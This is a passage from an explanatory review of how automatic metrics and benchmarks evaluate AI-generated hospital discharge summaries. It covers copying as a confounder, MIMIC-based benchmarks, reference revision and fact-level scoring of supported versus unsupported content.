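They also tried FactScore, which uses a model trained to check scientific claims, and ReDRESS, which automatically corrects a summary and measures how much it changed. For comparison they included *coverage*, which uses no language model or medical knowledge. It is roughly the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source.

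| Metric | Correlation with clinicians' error rate |
|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.54 |
| CTC | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 |
| Coverage | 0.46 |
| Entailment | 0.45 |
| FactScore | 0.44 |
| ReDRESS | 0.32 |

Coverage, a count of copied words, did about as well as the entailment metric and better than FactScore and ReDRESS. Squaring each metric's correlation gives the share of the variation in clinicians' error marks that it accounts for, about 29% for BARTScore and 21% for coverage. BARTScore therefore improved fairly little on coverage, even though it uses a sophisticated language model.

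Even these figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each is for the best of several versions of the metric, and the researchers identified that version using the same 245 sentences. The sample is also small. A correlation of 0.54 from 245 independent observations would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.62, and the true uncertainty is greater because the sentences come from only 29 summaries. The metrics in the middle of the table could easily rank differently in another sample.

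### How much of the source to compare

A source-based metric needs some source text to compare with each summary sentence, and an admission can have far more than the metric can process. The usual solution is source alignment, which means selecting the parts of the notes that seem to belong to the sentence. Adams and colleagues tried seven ways of doing this with 42 versions of the metrics. Five of them show the pattern:

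| Source text supplied to the metric | Average number of sentences | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest sentences that together best match the wording | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Five sentences with the highest ROUGE scores | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Best-matching section of a note | 13.2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Every sentence that shares a medical concept | 15.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
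| Full source, shortened to fit the metric | 921 before shortening | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

On average, metrics did best when given about one source sentence and were almost useless when given the full source. Splitting up the summary also helped. A version of BARTScore trained on Columbia hospital courses had a correlation of 0.52 when it processed one summary sentence at a time and 0.44 when it processed the whole summary at once.

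The metrics did better on average with shorter source text because developers built most of them for short news articles, and because only a few sentences in the notes are relevant to any one statement. However, the single best result came with a whole section of about 13 sentences, so shorter text is not necessarily better for the best metric.

The way source sentences were selected may also explain part of the result. ROUGE selects the source sentence whose wording is closest to that of the summary sentence. If LED copied a sentence, the metric compares two nearly identical texts, but if LED reworded it, the selected sentence may be a poor match even when the statement is true. Every metric that uses ROUGE alignment therefore partly measures copying.

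It is also clinically risky. Adams and colleagues give the example of a summary that reports an outdated laboratory value. Alignment finds the note with that value, so the statement appears supported, and only the later notes show that the value has changed. The copied advice to rest would also appear supported for the same reason.

More recent evidence on alignment comes from outside medicine. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) matched summary sentences with sentences from stories, court judgments and computer science papers, then added the neighbouring sentences as context. Most scores went up. On the court judgments, adding two sentences on each side raised AlignScore, a newer metric, from 0.36 to 0.64. This does not contradict the Columbia result, because the study had no human judgements to compare the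 scores with. A higher score means that the metric found more support for the summaries, not necessarily that it agreed better with people about which sentences are wrong.

### Copying as a confounder

The good result for coverage raises the possibility that the other metrics are also largely measuring copying. Two statistics describe how extractive a summary is. Suppose f₁, f₂, … are the lengths in words of the fragments that the summary shares with the source, and n is the summary's length:

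- coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) ÷ n
- density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) ÷ n

Squaring makes long passages count for much more. A 20-word summary that shares 16 words with the source has a coverage of 0.8 however the words are arranged. If the 16 words are scattered, its density is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. If they form one unbroken passage, its density is 16² ÷ 20, or 12.8.

| Hospital courses by | Coverage | Density |
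|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (references) | 0.88 | 12.0 |
| LED | 0.95 | 39.1 |

LED thus copied much longer passages than the clinicians did. For a model like this, a measure of copying detects errors fairly well, because LED is more likely to make something up or join the wrong facts when it departs from the patient's notes than when it copies them. Copying is therefore a confounder. A metric can correlate with the clinicians' marks because both are related to copying, even if the metric cannot tell a true statement from a false one.

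Adams and colleagues found several signs of this. Metrics whose scores followed coverage and density more closely tended to match the clinicians better. Training on clinical text, which usually helps language models with medical tasks, made the metrics slightly worse. The average correlation of BARTScore, CTC and entailment was 0.50 for the versions trained on general text, 0.48 after training on medical text, and 0.47 when the underlying model had medical training as well. A likely reason is that BARTScore and CTC learned from clinicians' hospital courses, which contain more rewording, and so became less sensitive to copying. That would help in judging reworded text, but it was a disadvantage on LED's summaries. The clinicians' hospital courses are also imperfect examples of faithful writing, because they contain statements that the notes do not support, which the same group had tried to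 correct in 2022.

Adding coverage to the metrics gave similar evidence. It raised the correlation for the news-trained BARTScore only from 0.539 to 0.542, as one would expect if that metric already reflected copying, but raised the correlation for the version trained on clinical text from 0.522 to 0.547.

The most telling test used only the quarter of LED's sentences with the least copying. On those sentences, the news-trained BARTScore had a correlation of only 0.30 with the clinicians' judgments, compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for the two versions trained on clinical text. Coverage's correlation fell the most. A quarter of 245 is only about 61 sentences, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.43 could be due to chance. But it is in the direction the confounding explanation predicts, and Adams and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that metrics without clinical training "overly rely on copy-and-pasted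 text".

The researchers also tried to build a metric that depends less on copying. They took several metrics that matched the clinicians' marks well but were less closely related to coverage, averaged their scores on a larger set of LED summaries, and trained a new model to predict the average. Its correlation with the clinicians' marks was 0.56, or 0.57 with coverage added. The best single metric with coverage had 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They had also used the clinicians' marks to choose which metrics to average, so this was not an independent test of the new metric.

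### Missing details and whole omissions

The metrics' performance depended heavily on the type of error. BARTScore was the best existing metric for errors overall, entailment was best for incorrect details, and CTC was best for elements not in the notes. CTC's result is unsurprising because it is trained to find inserted words. All the metrics did badly on missing details.

Coverage had a correlation of 0.39 with the rate of elements not in the notes, 0.25 with incorrect details and 0.02 with missing details. An element not in the notes usually contains words that the notes lack, so a count of shared words can detect it. An incorrect detail may use only words from the notes but combine them wrongly. A sentence with a missing detail can be an exact copy of one in the notes, with no sign of the error in its wording.

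The metrics detected elements that were not in the notes much better than they detected missing details, although the clinicians marked similar numbers of each (about 30 and 27), so rarity does not explain the poor result for missing details. Source alignment probably makes detection harder, because it selects the text most similar to the summary sentence, and the missing detail is likely to be somewhere else. For the patient admitted to the infectious disease service, a source sentence about the admission would fully support the summary, while the patient's spitting up blood might appear only in another note.

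The labels also leave out the most serious kind of omission, where the summary never mentions an element. Clinicians could mark a missing detail only on an element that LED had mentioned, so the 3% does not measure how much LED omitted. Errors became more frequent towards the end of the summaries, so cutting the last few sentences of each would probably have lowered the error rate, but it would also have removed the discharge instructions.

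In a 2024 thesis, Adams argues that researchers should judge faithfulness and relevance together. If a summary mentions a symptom but not that it went away, it leaves out relevant information and gives a false impression of the patient's condition. He suggests that a future metric use the entire record and have a large language model point to the evidence for each judgement. That would keep the benefit of short, relevant passages while keeping the notes that might reveal an omission. Newer results suggest that existing source-based metrics do not measure completeness. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) found that SummaC scores were only weakly related to how far models' and doctors' summaries agreed on facts that the notes support.

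### How far the results apply to current models

The study's error rates, including the 18% figure, are not a reliable guide to how a 2026 model would perform. LED is much smaller and older than the models hospitals now use, the notes date from 2010 to 2014, and all the patients attended one hospital's HIV clinic. In the thesis, Adams trained two newer small models, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, both from 2023, on about 167,000 more recent Columbia admissions. Their summaries were fluent and had ROUGE-1 scores of around 0.50, but they still often contained fabrications and missed important medical concepts.

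The findings about metrics remain more relevant today, particularly the one about copying. Larger language models tend to reword more than LED did, so BARTScore's 0.30 on LED's least copied sentences may be a better guide for their summaries than its overall 0.54, though neither figure comes from a current model.

Mujahid and colleagues provide more recent support. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to leave the facts intact, then compared six source-based metrics before and after. All six were sensitive to some of the changes. On court judgments, BARTScore fell with nearly every kind of rewriting, though it was fairly stable on the other texts. MiniCheck, a newer metric, changed little overall, but its scores were less stable when GPT-4o expressed the same fact with a negation, especially in the court judgments. This weakness is worrying for medicine,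 where many findings are negative. The study included no clinical text. It also had no human checks of the rewrites, so some may have introduced real errors that should lower the score.

Better models also make metrics harder to test. LED made nearly five errors per summary, so there were plenty of bad sentences to test whether the metrics could tell them from good ones. If a current model makes one error in several summaries, 29 admissions would yield only a handful of errors, and a correlation based on so few would be close to meaningless. Repeating the Columbia study today would take many more summaries and far more than ten hours of clinicians' time.

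## Two public hospital-course benchmarks built from one Boston hospital's records

Columbia's records are not public, so other teams cannot test their models on them. Many instead use MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases with de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two public benchmarks for hospital courses use this hospital's records. Aali and colleagues built the first, MIMIC-IV-BHC (short for "brief hospital course"), for their 2024 comparison of models. The second is "Discharge Me!", a competition held the same year.

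The notes in the current version, MIMIC-IV, include 331,794 discharge summaries for 145,915 patients. They date from 2008 to 2019, according to *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of whether the numerical data that language models produce can leak private information. To get the notes, researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Because of these terms, Aali and colleagues did not release the models they had trained on MIMIC notes, although other approved users can request them.

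*MTDiag* (2026) describes how software replaced names, dates and other identifying details with three underscores. A hospital course in this collection may therefore open with gaps where the patient's name and admission date were. The gaps make it harder for a model to work out the order of events.

### How Aali and colleagues built MIMIC-IV-BHC

The collection consists of pairs, each with a source and a reference. Aali and colleagues made both from a single discharge summary:

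1. They used pattern-matching software to find the heading "Brief Hospital Course" and cut out the text below it. This text became the reference. They dropped discharge summaries that had no such section.
2. They kept the rest of the same discharge summary as the source.
3. They cleaned up the spacing, removed stray symbols and gave the section headings a uniform format.
4. They excluded hospital courses shorter than 100 characters. They also kept only documents that state the patient's sex, so that researchers could compare results for women and men.
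5. They checked 100 randomly chosen pairs by hand.

This left 270,033 pairs, about 81% of the original discharge summaries. The sources average 2,267 tokens and the references 564. Other papers give different totals, such as the 125,123 hospital courses that *MTDiag* counts in version 1.2.0, so two studies that name this dataset may have used different sets of patients.

Aali and colleagues sorted pairs into three groups by source length and took 2,000 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each. Their main comparison used only the group with the shortest sources. Those sources averaged 711 tokens, and their references averaged 104. The notes from an average Columbia admission were more than ten times as long as these sources, so results from the short group are weak evidence about long and complicated stays.

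### A source that already contains the diagnosis

Aali and colleagues print an example pair from a woman with a torn spleen after a routine colonoscopy. The source text lists "Splenic laceration" as both the chief complaint and the discharge diagnosis. It also records that she was alert at discharge and went home. The discharge instructions, which are addressed to the patient, begin with her stay in intensive care for monitoring. A model can take the diagnosis, the main event and the outcome from these sections, so it only has to put them into a narrative.

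This task is easier than the one a model would have in a hospital. Early notes often contain suspicions that later tests rule out, and a model working from them has to determine which diagnosis proved correct and which treatments mattered. In MIMIC-IV-BHC, the discharging team has already done this. A good score on the benchmark is evidence that a model can rewrite a nearly finished discharge summary, but it doesn't establish that the model can reconstruct a hospital stay from raw notes.

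In another respect the task can be impossible, because the source has no progress notes to supply the information lost when the hospital course is removed. Suppose the woman had received a blood transfusion on her second day and her doctor had mentioned it only in the hospital course. The source would then not mention the transfusion, and a faithful model could not report it. Using earlier notes as the source does not solve this problem, since Dua and colleagues found that such notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in doctors' discharge summaries.

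Researchers can make the test stricter by removing more of the document. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents predict a patient's diagnoses. To write the hospital course, the model receives these predictions and a source without the discharge-diagnosis section. If the source still includes the discharge instructions, the diagnosis may still appear there in plain language.

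### The highest-scoring model and the clinicians' choice

Aali and colleagues compared five models, the newest from 2023. They could download and retrain three, Clinical-T5-Large, FLAN-UL2 and Llama2-13B. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers tried a bare prompt ("brief hospital course"), a fuller instruction, and a prompt with one example pair from the training set. They also fine-tuned the three downloadable models, continuing their training on the 2,000 pairs.

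They then scored the models on 70 test cases with BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The fine-tuned Llama2-13B had the highest BLEU and BERTScore, but the fine-tuned Clinical-T5-Large did about as well on BERTScore and ROUGE-L. This should raise doubts about the metrics, because Clinical-T5-Large accepts only 512 tokens, too few to fit the whole source in a typical case, while Llama2-13B could process all of it.

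Five clinicians read the remaining 30 cases. For each case, they received the note and three hospital courses in random order, one by the patient's own clinician, one by the fine-tuned Llama2-13B and one by GPT-4 (prompted with an example). Without knowing who or what had written each text, they rated it from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency. They preferred GPT-4's texts to both of the others on all four criteria (p < 0.001).

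| Author of the hospital course | Share of ratings from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| Llama2-13B, fine-tuned | 47% |
| Patient's own clinician | 40% |

Llama2-13B and the patients' clinicians did not differ significantly. The readers also left comments in 37 of their 150 reviews, and in these GPT-4 had the fewest factual mistakes, omissions of critical information and fabrications. Clinicians therefore ranked GPT-4 and Llama2-13B in the opposite order from BLEU and BERTScore.

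### How fine-tuning can raise overlap without raising quality

Much of the reversal comes from the references. The clinicians' original hospital courses are the references, so they would get a perfect score on every reference-based metric, but the readers gave most of them a 1 or a 2. A model that imitates them closely scores higher on the metrics but is likely to reproduce their faults. Llama2-13B was trained to imitate them, and its ratings were close to theirs.

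A model trained on two thousand pairs from one hospital learns how that hospital's doctors write, including the usual length of a hospital course, how it opens, and which abbreviations and stock phrases they use. The test references also have these features, so learning them raises the overlap for almost any patient, whether or not the summary describes the case correctly.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the reference for the woman with the torn spleen contains this sentence:

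> She was admitted to the surgical service for observation, remained stable and was discharged home.

A fine-tuned model writes, "She was admitted to the medical service for antibiotics, remained stable and was discharged home." The ward and the treatment are wrong, but 13 of the 15 words match the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 0.87. Another model writes, "A tear in her spleen was monitored overnight; her blood count held steady and she went home." If the source supports this, it is correct and more useful to the next doctor, but it shares four words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25.

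The Columbia experiment with other patients' hospital courses had already pointed to this effect of a shared style, and the Boston results on longer documents are consistent with it. Llama2-13B's BERTScore fell as the sources got longer, while GPT-4's stayed about the same. Versions of Llama2-13B trained only on short sources did worse on long ones, as expected if they had partly learned the typical form of a short hospital course.

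Aali and colleagues' study cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the difference between the models, so it does not prove that fine-tuning makes summaries worse. GPT-4 was more capable than Llama2-13B to begin with. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4, and they did not ask the clinicians to rate Llama2-13B without fine-tuning.

The low ratings for the patients' own clinicians also call for some caution, because the readers judged factual correctness against the note with the hospital course removed. If a doctor had mentioned a true event that appeared nowhere else in the note, the readers could not have confirmed it and could have counted it as a fabrication. This was less likely to happen with GPT-4's summaries, because GPT-4 was given only the text of the note.

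### How far to trust the reader study

Agreement among the five readers was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected coefficient like kappa) of 0.47 across all their ratings. Three were radiologists, one was a nurse and one was a specialist in internal medicine. Radiologists do not usually take over a patient's care after discharge, and Aali and colleagues acknowledge that clinical doctors are the usual readers of discharge summaries. A general practitioner might have cared less about fluency and more about whether the text explained a change in medication.

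These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and 47%. The metric results are less reliable, because 70 short cases may be too few to separate models with similar scores.

The 70 cases scored by the metrics and the 30 reviewed by clinicians also came from different patients. Aali and colleagues separated them to keep the two parts of the study independent. The study is therefore not a meta-evaluation like the one at Columbia, which compared metric scores and clinicians' marks for the same sentences. It shows that the metrics ranked two models differently from the clinicians, but not how often a metric would give the higher score to the worse of two summaries of the same stay.

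### "Discharge Me!" and a study with three expert-reviewed admissions

"Discharge Me!" was a shared task, a competition in which research teams all had to generate the same two sections of the discharge summary, the brief hospital course and the discharge instructions. The organisers ranked entries on a leaderboard that included overlap metrics and BERTScore, so teams had a reason to imitate the wording of the references.

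Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, compared their results with that leaderboard. Their best model by automatic scores was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Its ROUGE-1 averaged 10.6 out of 100 over the two sections and its BLEU averaged 2.0, which would have put it near the bottom. Yet its BERTScore was 13.44% better than the top entry's. Rodrigues and Lopes conclude that Gemini expressed the right content in different words.

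That may be too generous, since BERTScores from two papers are comparable only if the settings match. Scores also depend on how the text is divided. Gemini's BERTScore was 85.1 for whole discharge summaries but averaged 57.2 for the two sections. One likely reason is that Rodrigues and Lopes compared against an empty text whenever a section was missing. The test cases also differed from those in the competition.

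Their main experiment set a harder task than MIMIC-IV-BHC. They used MIMIC-III, an older collection from the Boston hospital's critical care units covering 2001 to 2012, and asked models to write the entire discharge summary. The source was the notes written during the stay, mostly nursing notes, radiology reports and heart-tracing reports. To fit the smaller models, they excluded admissions with more than 7,600 tokens of notes, which left 21,339 of 47,006. In the 982 test admissions, the notes averaged 2,078 words and the doctors' discharge summaries 2,081, so the "summary" was about as long as its source. Much of its content could not have come from the notes.

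A clinical expert then read each model's output for three admissions and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | SummaC | Completeness (three admissions) | Correctness (three admissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an example | 30.9 | 85.1 | 57.1 | 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| GPT-4, with an example | 22.3 | 82.5 | 53.0 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 79.7 | 50.2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
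| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 14.0 | 77.9 | 52.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Gemini led on all three of these metrics, even the source-based SummaC, but the expert preferred GPT-4 and found its summaries more correct. Rodrigues and Lopes suspect that Gemini copied details from the example in its prompt, which was the same admission every time. This would have a similar effect to fine-tuning. An example from the same hospital shows the model how a discharge summary there should look, which raises the overlap with the reference, but it also gives the model another patient's facts to mix in.

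The metrics did identify the worst model. Llama2-7B often produced repetitive or incoherent text, and it had the lowest ROUGE-1 and BERTScore of the four. Its BERTScore of 77.9 still looks respectable, even though the expert gave its output the lowest possible mark on every criterion.

Fine-tuning had little effect on overlap here, raising Mistral-7B's ROUGE-1 by 0.74 points and slightly lowering Llama2-7B's. It therefore does not always produce the effect that Aali and colleagues found, which may depend on whether the source contains enough information for a model to write about the right things in the hospital's style.

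One expert's review of three admissions is too little evidence to establish that GPT-4 was better. The expert works in Portugal and may not have known some of the American abbreviations. Rodrigues and Lopes call the review preliminary. The review is best read as a second, much weaker case of the reversal in the Aali study.

### The Boston records in studies from 2025 and 2026

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, one of which uses MIMIC-IV hospital courses. The best overall score was 55.5 out of 100, for Gemini 1.5 Pro with five examples in the prompt. That score averages tasks as different as billing codes and diagnosis, so it doesn't measure performance on hospital courses alone. Adding examples improved the results of 91 of the 95 models, even though Wu and colleagues picked the examples at random. Part of that gain probably came from showing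 the models the expected form of the answer.

Overlap metrics are still in use. In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) tested a system that selects sentences from the source, drafts a summary, looks for unsupported statements and rewrites them. On MIMIC-IV-BHC it scored 21.6 on ROUGE-L and 84.5 on BERTScore, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model used without these steps, scored 10.7 and 81.9. ConTextual, an earlier system, scored only 11.0 on ROUGE-L. But when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters graded the summaries from 1 to 5, ConTextual scored 4.55 for factual consistency and AgenticSum 4.01.

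The same judge also found less fabrication in AgenticSum's summaries than in ConTextual's, which is hard to reconcile with the lower mark for consistency. A judge that small may be unreliable. Piya and Beheshti also ran a survey in which 23 people compared drafts with AgenticSum's corrected versions and found the corrected versions better. The survey covered only three cases, all the drafts contained fabrications before correction, and most participants did not have a medical degree.

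Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, counted errors instead of measuring resemblance, which gives a more useful picture. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, wrote hospital courses for 500 MIMIC-IV documents. GPT-5 then checked every summary sentence against the source and every important source sentence against the summary. It found no support for 6.1% of the summary sentences, or about one per summary. Of the source sentences it marked as important, 48.6% were missing from the summary. Some of these omissions are harmless because a hospital course is meant to be short. Still, omission was far more common than fabrication, even though the source was an organized discharge summary rather than raw notes.

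Two clinicians checked GPT-5's labels on 16 of the documents. They mostly agreed with each other about omissions, and GPT-5 agreed with them nearly as well. They agreed much less about unsupported statements. Of 228 summary sentences, one clinician marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked 6, but both marked only 4 of the same sentences. With so few errors and so little agreement about them, it would be hard to use these documents to test a faithfulness metric the way Adams and colleagues did.

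The omission figure still depends on the reference. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 use the doctor's hospital course as a guide to which source sentences were important, so GPT-5 may have missed important information that the doctor had wrongly left out.

Clinicians who review such drafts may not notice what is missing. In a small trial using MIMIC hospital courses and notes from recorded consultations, Bedi and colleagues asked three clinicians to highlight important content that the summaries had left out. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified and spent about 11 minutes on each review. When software flagged likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together caught 79.0%. For the hospital courses, however, the software had to highlight 62% of the source to reach its safety target, so a doctor would still have to reread most of the document.

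## When the reference contains facts the model was never given

A doctor writing a discharge summary has usually examined the patient, talked with colleagues and decided what should happen after discharge. A model drafting the same document has only the notes from earlier in the stay. If the doctor arranges a cardiology appointment on the last morning and records it only in the discharge summary, the model can't include it without guessing. A reference-based metric still lowers the model's score for leaving it out, just as it would for leaving out the diagnosis.

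Researchers call such content "unsupported", meaning only that the source given to the model does not back it up. Discharge summaries contain a lot of it. In *Extractive Summarization of EHR Discharge Notes*, Alsentzer and Kim (2018) took the medical concepts in 55,177 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the older Boston collection, and looked for them in the same patients' other notes. On average, they found 37.5% of the concepts in notes from the same stay and 43.1% in notes from any stay. The share was higher for some sections, at 80.7% for procedures and 58.0% for discharge medications. These figures are rough because the matching software makes mistakes.

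### Revising the references before training

Unsupported content in references causes trouble in training as well as in scoring. A model trained on such references learns to mention drugs and events that are not in the notes, so it is likely to invent some. With news articles, researchers often discard the bad references. In his thesis, Adams explains that this does not suit hospital courses, because almost every one has some unsupported content.

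Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. Their references were MIMIC-III hospital courses, and the source was all the notes written before discharge. Only 60% of the medical terms in the references (diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests) appeared in the source. Adams and colleagues counted a sentence as supported if the source contained all its medical terms and its BERTScore precision against the closest source sentences was at least 0.75. By this definition, 41% of sentences were supported, which left 595,300 to rewrite.

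Nobody had examples of correct rewrites to learn from, so the researchers made their own:

1. They took the supported sentences and had a language model corrupt them by swapping medical terms for related ones and filling in deleted passages. This produced plausible but false versions.
2. They trained a second model, the reviser, to restore the true sentence from a false version and the matching source sentences. The training also penalised it for producing false versions.
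3. They ran the reviser on the unsupported sentences. It wrote ten candidates for each, copying more or less from the source, and the software kept the one with the best score.
4. They trained summarisation models on the revised references, including LED, the model from the Columbia study.

| References used to train LED | Medical terms in its summaries that are not in the source | Supported reference terms it included |
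|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Filtered, keeping only well-supported references | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Revised, with more copying | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Revised, with more rewording | 5.6% | 57.1% |

The last column excludes reference terms that are missing from the source, so a model is not penalized for omitting facts it was never given. Filtering halved the share of terms not in the source, but it cut the training set from about 45,000 examples to 6,000 and slightly reduced coverage. Revision improved both measures.

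Part of this improvement was to be expected, because the researchers graded the trained models with term matching and BERTScore, the same metrics they had used to decide which sentences to rewrite. They had also used BERTScore to choose the rewrites. A clinician's ratings are more independent, though they cover only ten patients. On a scale of 1 to 5 for consistency with the notes, LED averaged 1.5 when trained on the original references, 3.2 on the filtered ones and 3.5 on the reworded ones. Revision therefore improved consistency a lot, but only slightly more than filtering did. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7, perhaps because the reviser rewrote each sentence without taking the surrounding ones into account.

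The paper's opening example suggests that a rewrite can pass these checks and still be wrong. The doctor had written that a coughing patient received Robitussin, a cough medicine. The matching notes mention an occasional cough but no Robitussin, so the reviser removed the drug and wrote that she was on BiPAP (breathing support through a mask) when she reached the ward. According to the notes, she had come off BiPAP before her transfer and spent the night without it. The reviser replaced a sentence that was probably true with one that appears to be false, but the new sentence passes a check for medical terms because the word "BiPAP" is in the notes.

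### How FairSumEval sorts the facts

Revised references can help train a model, but a score against the doctors' original text still doesn't distinguish facts the model missed from facts it was never given. FairSumEval, introduced by Dua and colleagues, separates them by keeping the original reference and checking which of its facts are in the source.

The test used 200 MIMIC-III admissions and whole discharge summaries, not just hospital courses. Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine, each wrote a discharge summary from the earlier notes. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then did the evaluation:

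1. It split the reference and the generated summary into single facts, such as "the patient has diabetes".
2. It checked whether the source supports each fact.
3. It checked whether the other summary contains each fact.

A reference fact that the generated summary lacks is an omission, and a generated fact that the reference lacks is an addition. The rest are matches. Sorting all three by whether the source supports the fact gives six groups. These are the counts for Llama, added up over the 200 admissions:

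| | Reference facts matched | Generated facts matched | Omissions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 2,091 | 3,240 | 4,210 | 3,574 |
| No support found | 516 | 946 | 26,705 | 2,657 |

Matches are counted separately in each direction because a match in one direction may not hold in the other. If the doctor wrote "left lower lobe pneumonia" and the model wrote "pneumonia", the reference contains the model's fact, but the model's summary does not contain the doctor's more specific one.

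The source supported 18.8% of the facts the doctors wrote, compared with 65.4% of Llama's and 63.5% of Med42's. The numbers of supported facts were similar, at 6,301 for the doctors, 6,814 for Llama and 7,560 for Med42. The percentages differ so much because the doctors also wrote 27,221 unsupported facts, while Llama wrote 3,603 and Med42 wrote 4,340.

A plain comparison with the reference would therefore be misleading. Llama covered 8% of the doctors' facts (2,607 of 33,522), but 33% of those it could have found in the source. That is still a weak result, although more than half of the facts Llama added came from the notes, and some may have been useful.

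### Soft IoU

Dua and colleagues turn the counts into two scores, one for supported facts and one for unsupported facts. IoU stands for "intersection over union", which is the number of shared facts divided by the number of facts in either summary. The "soft" version averages the two match counts, because the facts do not pair off neatly:

- M = (matched reference facts + matched generated facts) ÷ 2
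- Soft IoU = M ÷ (all reference facts + all generated facts − M)

For Llama's supported facts, M is (2,091 + 3,240) ÷ 2 = 2,665.5, and soft IoU is 2,665.5 ÷ (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.255. This score may make the overlap look smaller than it is, because each shared fact counts only once in the union. About 41% of the supported facts in the two sets of summaries had a match.

For the unsupported facts, M is (516 + 946) ÷ 2 = 731, and Soft IoU is 731 ÷ (27,221 + 3,603 − 731) = 0.024. The paper gives 0.030, because it calculates a score for each admission and then takes the average:

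| | Pooled counts | Average over admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, supported | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Llama, unsupported | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Med42, supported | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Med42, unsupported | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Pooling gives more weight to admissions with many facts, while averaging counts every admission equally. Suppose one admission has 10 shared facts out of 100 and another has 10 out of 1,000. Their scores are 0.10 and 0.01, which average 0.055, but pooling the facts gives 20 ÷ 1,100, or 0.018. The unsupported scores probably differ because a very long reference adds many facts to the pool, and the model cannot match them. The exact agreement for Llama's supported facts is a coincidence.

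Llama and Med42 both agreed with the doctors far more on supported facts than on unsupported ones, but an admission with a high score on one kind often had a low score on the other. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22 for Llama and 0.17 for Med42. Google's Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B showed a similar gap, though MedGemma's correlation was higher, at 0.40.

### What a ROUGE leaderboard would reward

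A measure of how well a model summarises its source should rise with agreement between the summary and the reference on facts the source supports. For Llama's summaries, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.10 with agreement on supported facts, compared with 0.49 for unsupported facts. The correlations for BLEU were 0.04 and 0.43. The pattern was the same for the other three models.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by ROUGE-L, and one model ends every summary with "discharged home in stable condition, follow up with your primary care doctor in one to two weeks". Many references contain something like this, so the sentence raises the model's average score even if the notes never mention a follow-up plan. The sentence is false for a patient who went to a nursing facility, but the score lost on that summary is small. A model that leaves the plan for the doctor to fill in would rank lower.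 Fine-tuned models pick up such stock phrases, so a team that selects models by ROUGE-L may choose the one whose unsupported statements best match the references.

This is an inference from the correlations, which compare one model's summaries of different patients, not different models. Length may also explain part of the pattern, and the correlations are not adjusted for it. The references had about 168 facts on average and Llama's summaries about 52. When the doctor wrote a short discharge summary, the two texts were closer in length, which would tend to raise both ROUGE-L and the score for unsupported facts. Even so, a correlation of 0.10 with supported facts is poor for a metric that researchers use to judge summarisation.

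### Checking the 18.8% figure

The figure depends on a strict rule. GPT-OSS could accept a fact only if the source states or clearly paraphrases every meaningful detail. If the doctor wrote "vancomycin 1 g twice daily for a line infection" and the notes mention vancomycin for a line infection but not the dose, a fact that includes the dose fails. Looser rules give higher figures, such as Alsentzer and Kim's 37.5% for single concepts. Adams, Shing and colleagues found 60%, also for single terms, but only in hospital courses, which may overlap more with the notes than the rest of a discharge summary does.

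The models' results also suggest that the rule is strict. About a third of Llama's facts failed, although Llama had only the source to work from. When Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 check hospital courses written by the same Llama model, it marked only 6.1% of the sentences as unsupported. Their task was easier, because the source was a nearly complete discharge summary and the model was less likely to invent a plan, but the rule probably explains some of the difference.

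A language model, GPT-OSS, made all these decisions, so Dua and colleagues had a second one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, judge 797 of the facts without seeing the first model's labels. The two agreed on 88.0%. Opus agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" labels and found support for 14.0% of the facts labelled unsupported. If those rates apply to the doctors' facts, the share with support rises from 18.8% to about 28% (0.188 × 0.899 + 0.812 × 0.140). The same correction leaves Llama at about 64%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but this kind of error is much too small to explain the gap between doctors and models.

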